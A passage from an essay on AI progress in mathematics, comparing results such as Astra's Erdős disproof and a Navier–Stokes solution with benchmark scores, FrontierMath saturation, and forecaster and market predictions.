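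Astra's disproof of Erdős's first problem, which uses a specially constructed sequence of matrices, is harder to dismiss. The October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem relied on two other new results from the same release, so the model's results had begun to build on one another. All of this work still answered questions that people had asked. Whether any of it contains a lasting concept will depend on what mathematicians do with it, which usually takes years to become clear.

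In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) is impatient with critics who keep changing the standard. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks people should stick to that standard, and attacks those who respond to each success by saying that nobody ever doubted AI could do it. His complaint is fair when aimed at anyone who once named such a problem as the test, but it has less force against people who asked for new theory from the start.

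### Scores as a stand-in for research

Forecasters like benchmark scores because a question about them usually has a definite answer, whereas research is harder to score. When Cotra announced that AI had met her condition of producing a paper fit for a top journal, several people replied that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. Referees in First Proof gave low marks for exposition, which supports this objection. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and counted the forecast as beaten "in spirit". She also notes that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

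FrontierMath was somewhat useful for predicting research progress. The models that improved on it also began to solve open problems, and anyone who had expected the test to saturate in 2026 would have been less surprised by what else happened that year. But its scores were little help in predicting when those problems would be solved. The unit distance disproof came in May, when the record on Tier 4 was 48%. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and 23% of them expected FrontierMath to be saturated by 2030. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in the same week that Tier 4 was reported saturated.

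In the AI Digest survey, too, accurate forecasts of scores didn't mean accurate forecasts of other outcomes. Participants predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly, but they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

Forecasting solutions to a fixed list of open problems would be closer to forecasting research progress. In mid-June, Manifold's traders gave a 74% chance that AI would solve a problem in the Solid Result tier of FrontierMath: Open Problems during 2026. Turturean solved one with GPT-5.6 Pro in July, but it is still undecided whether that counts as AI solving it.
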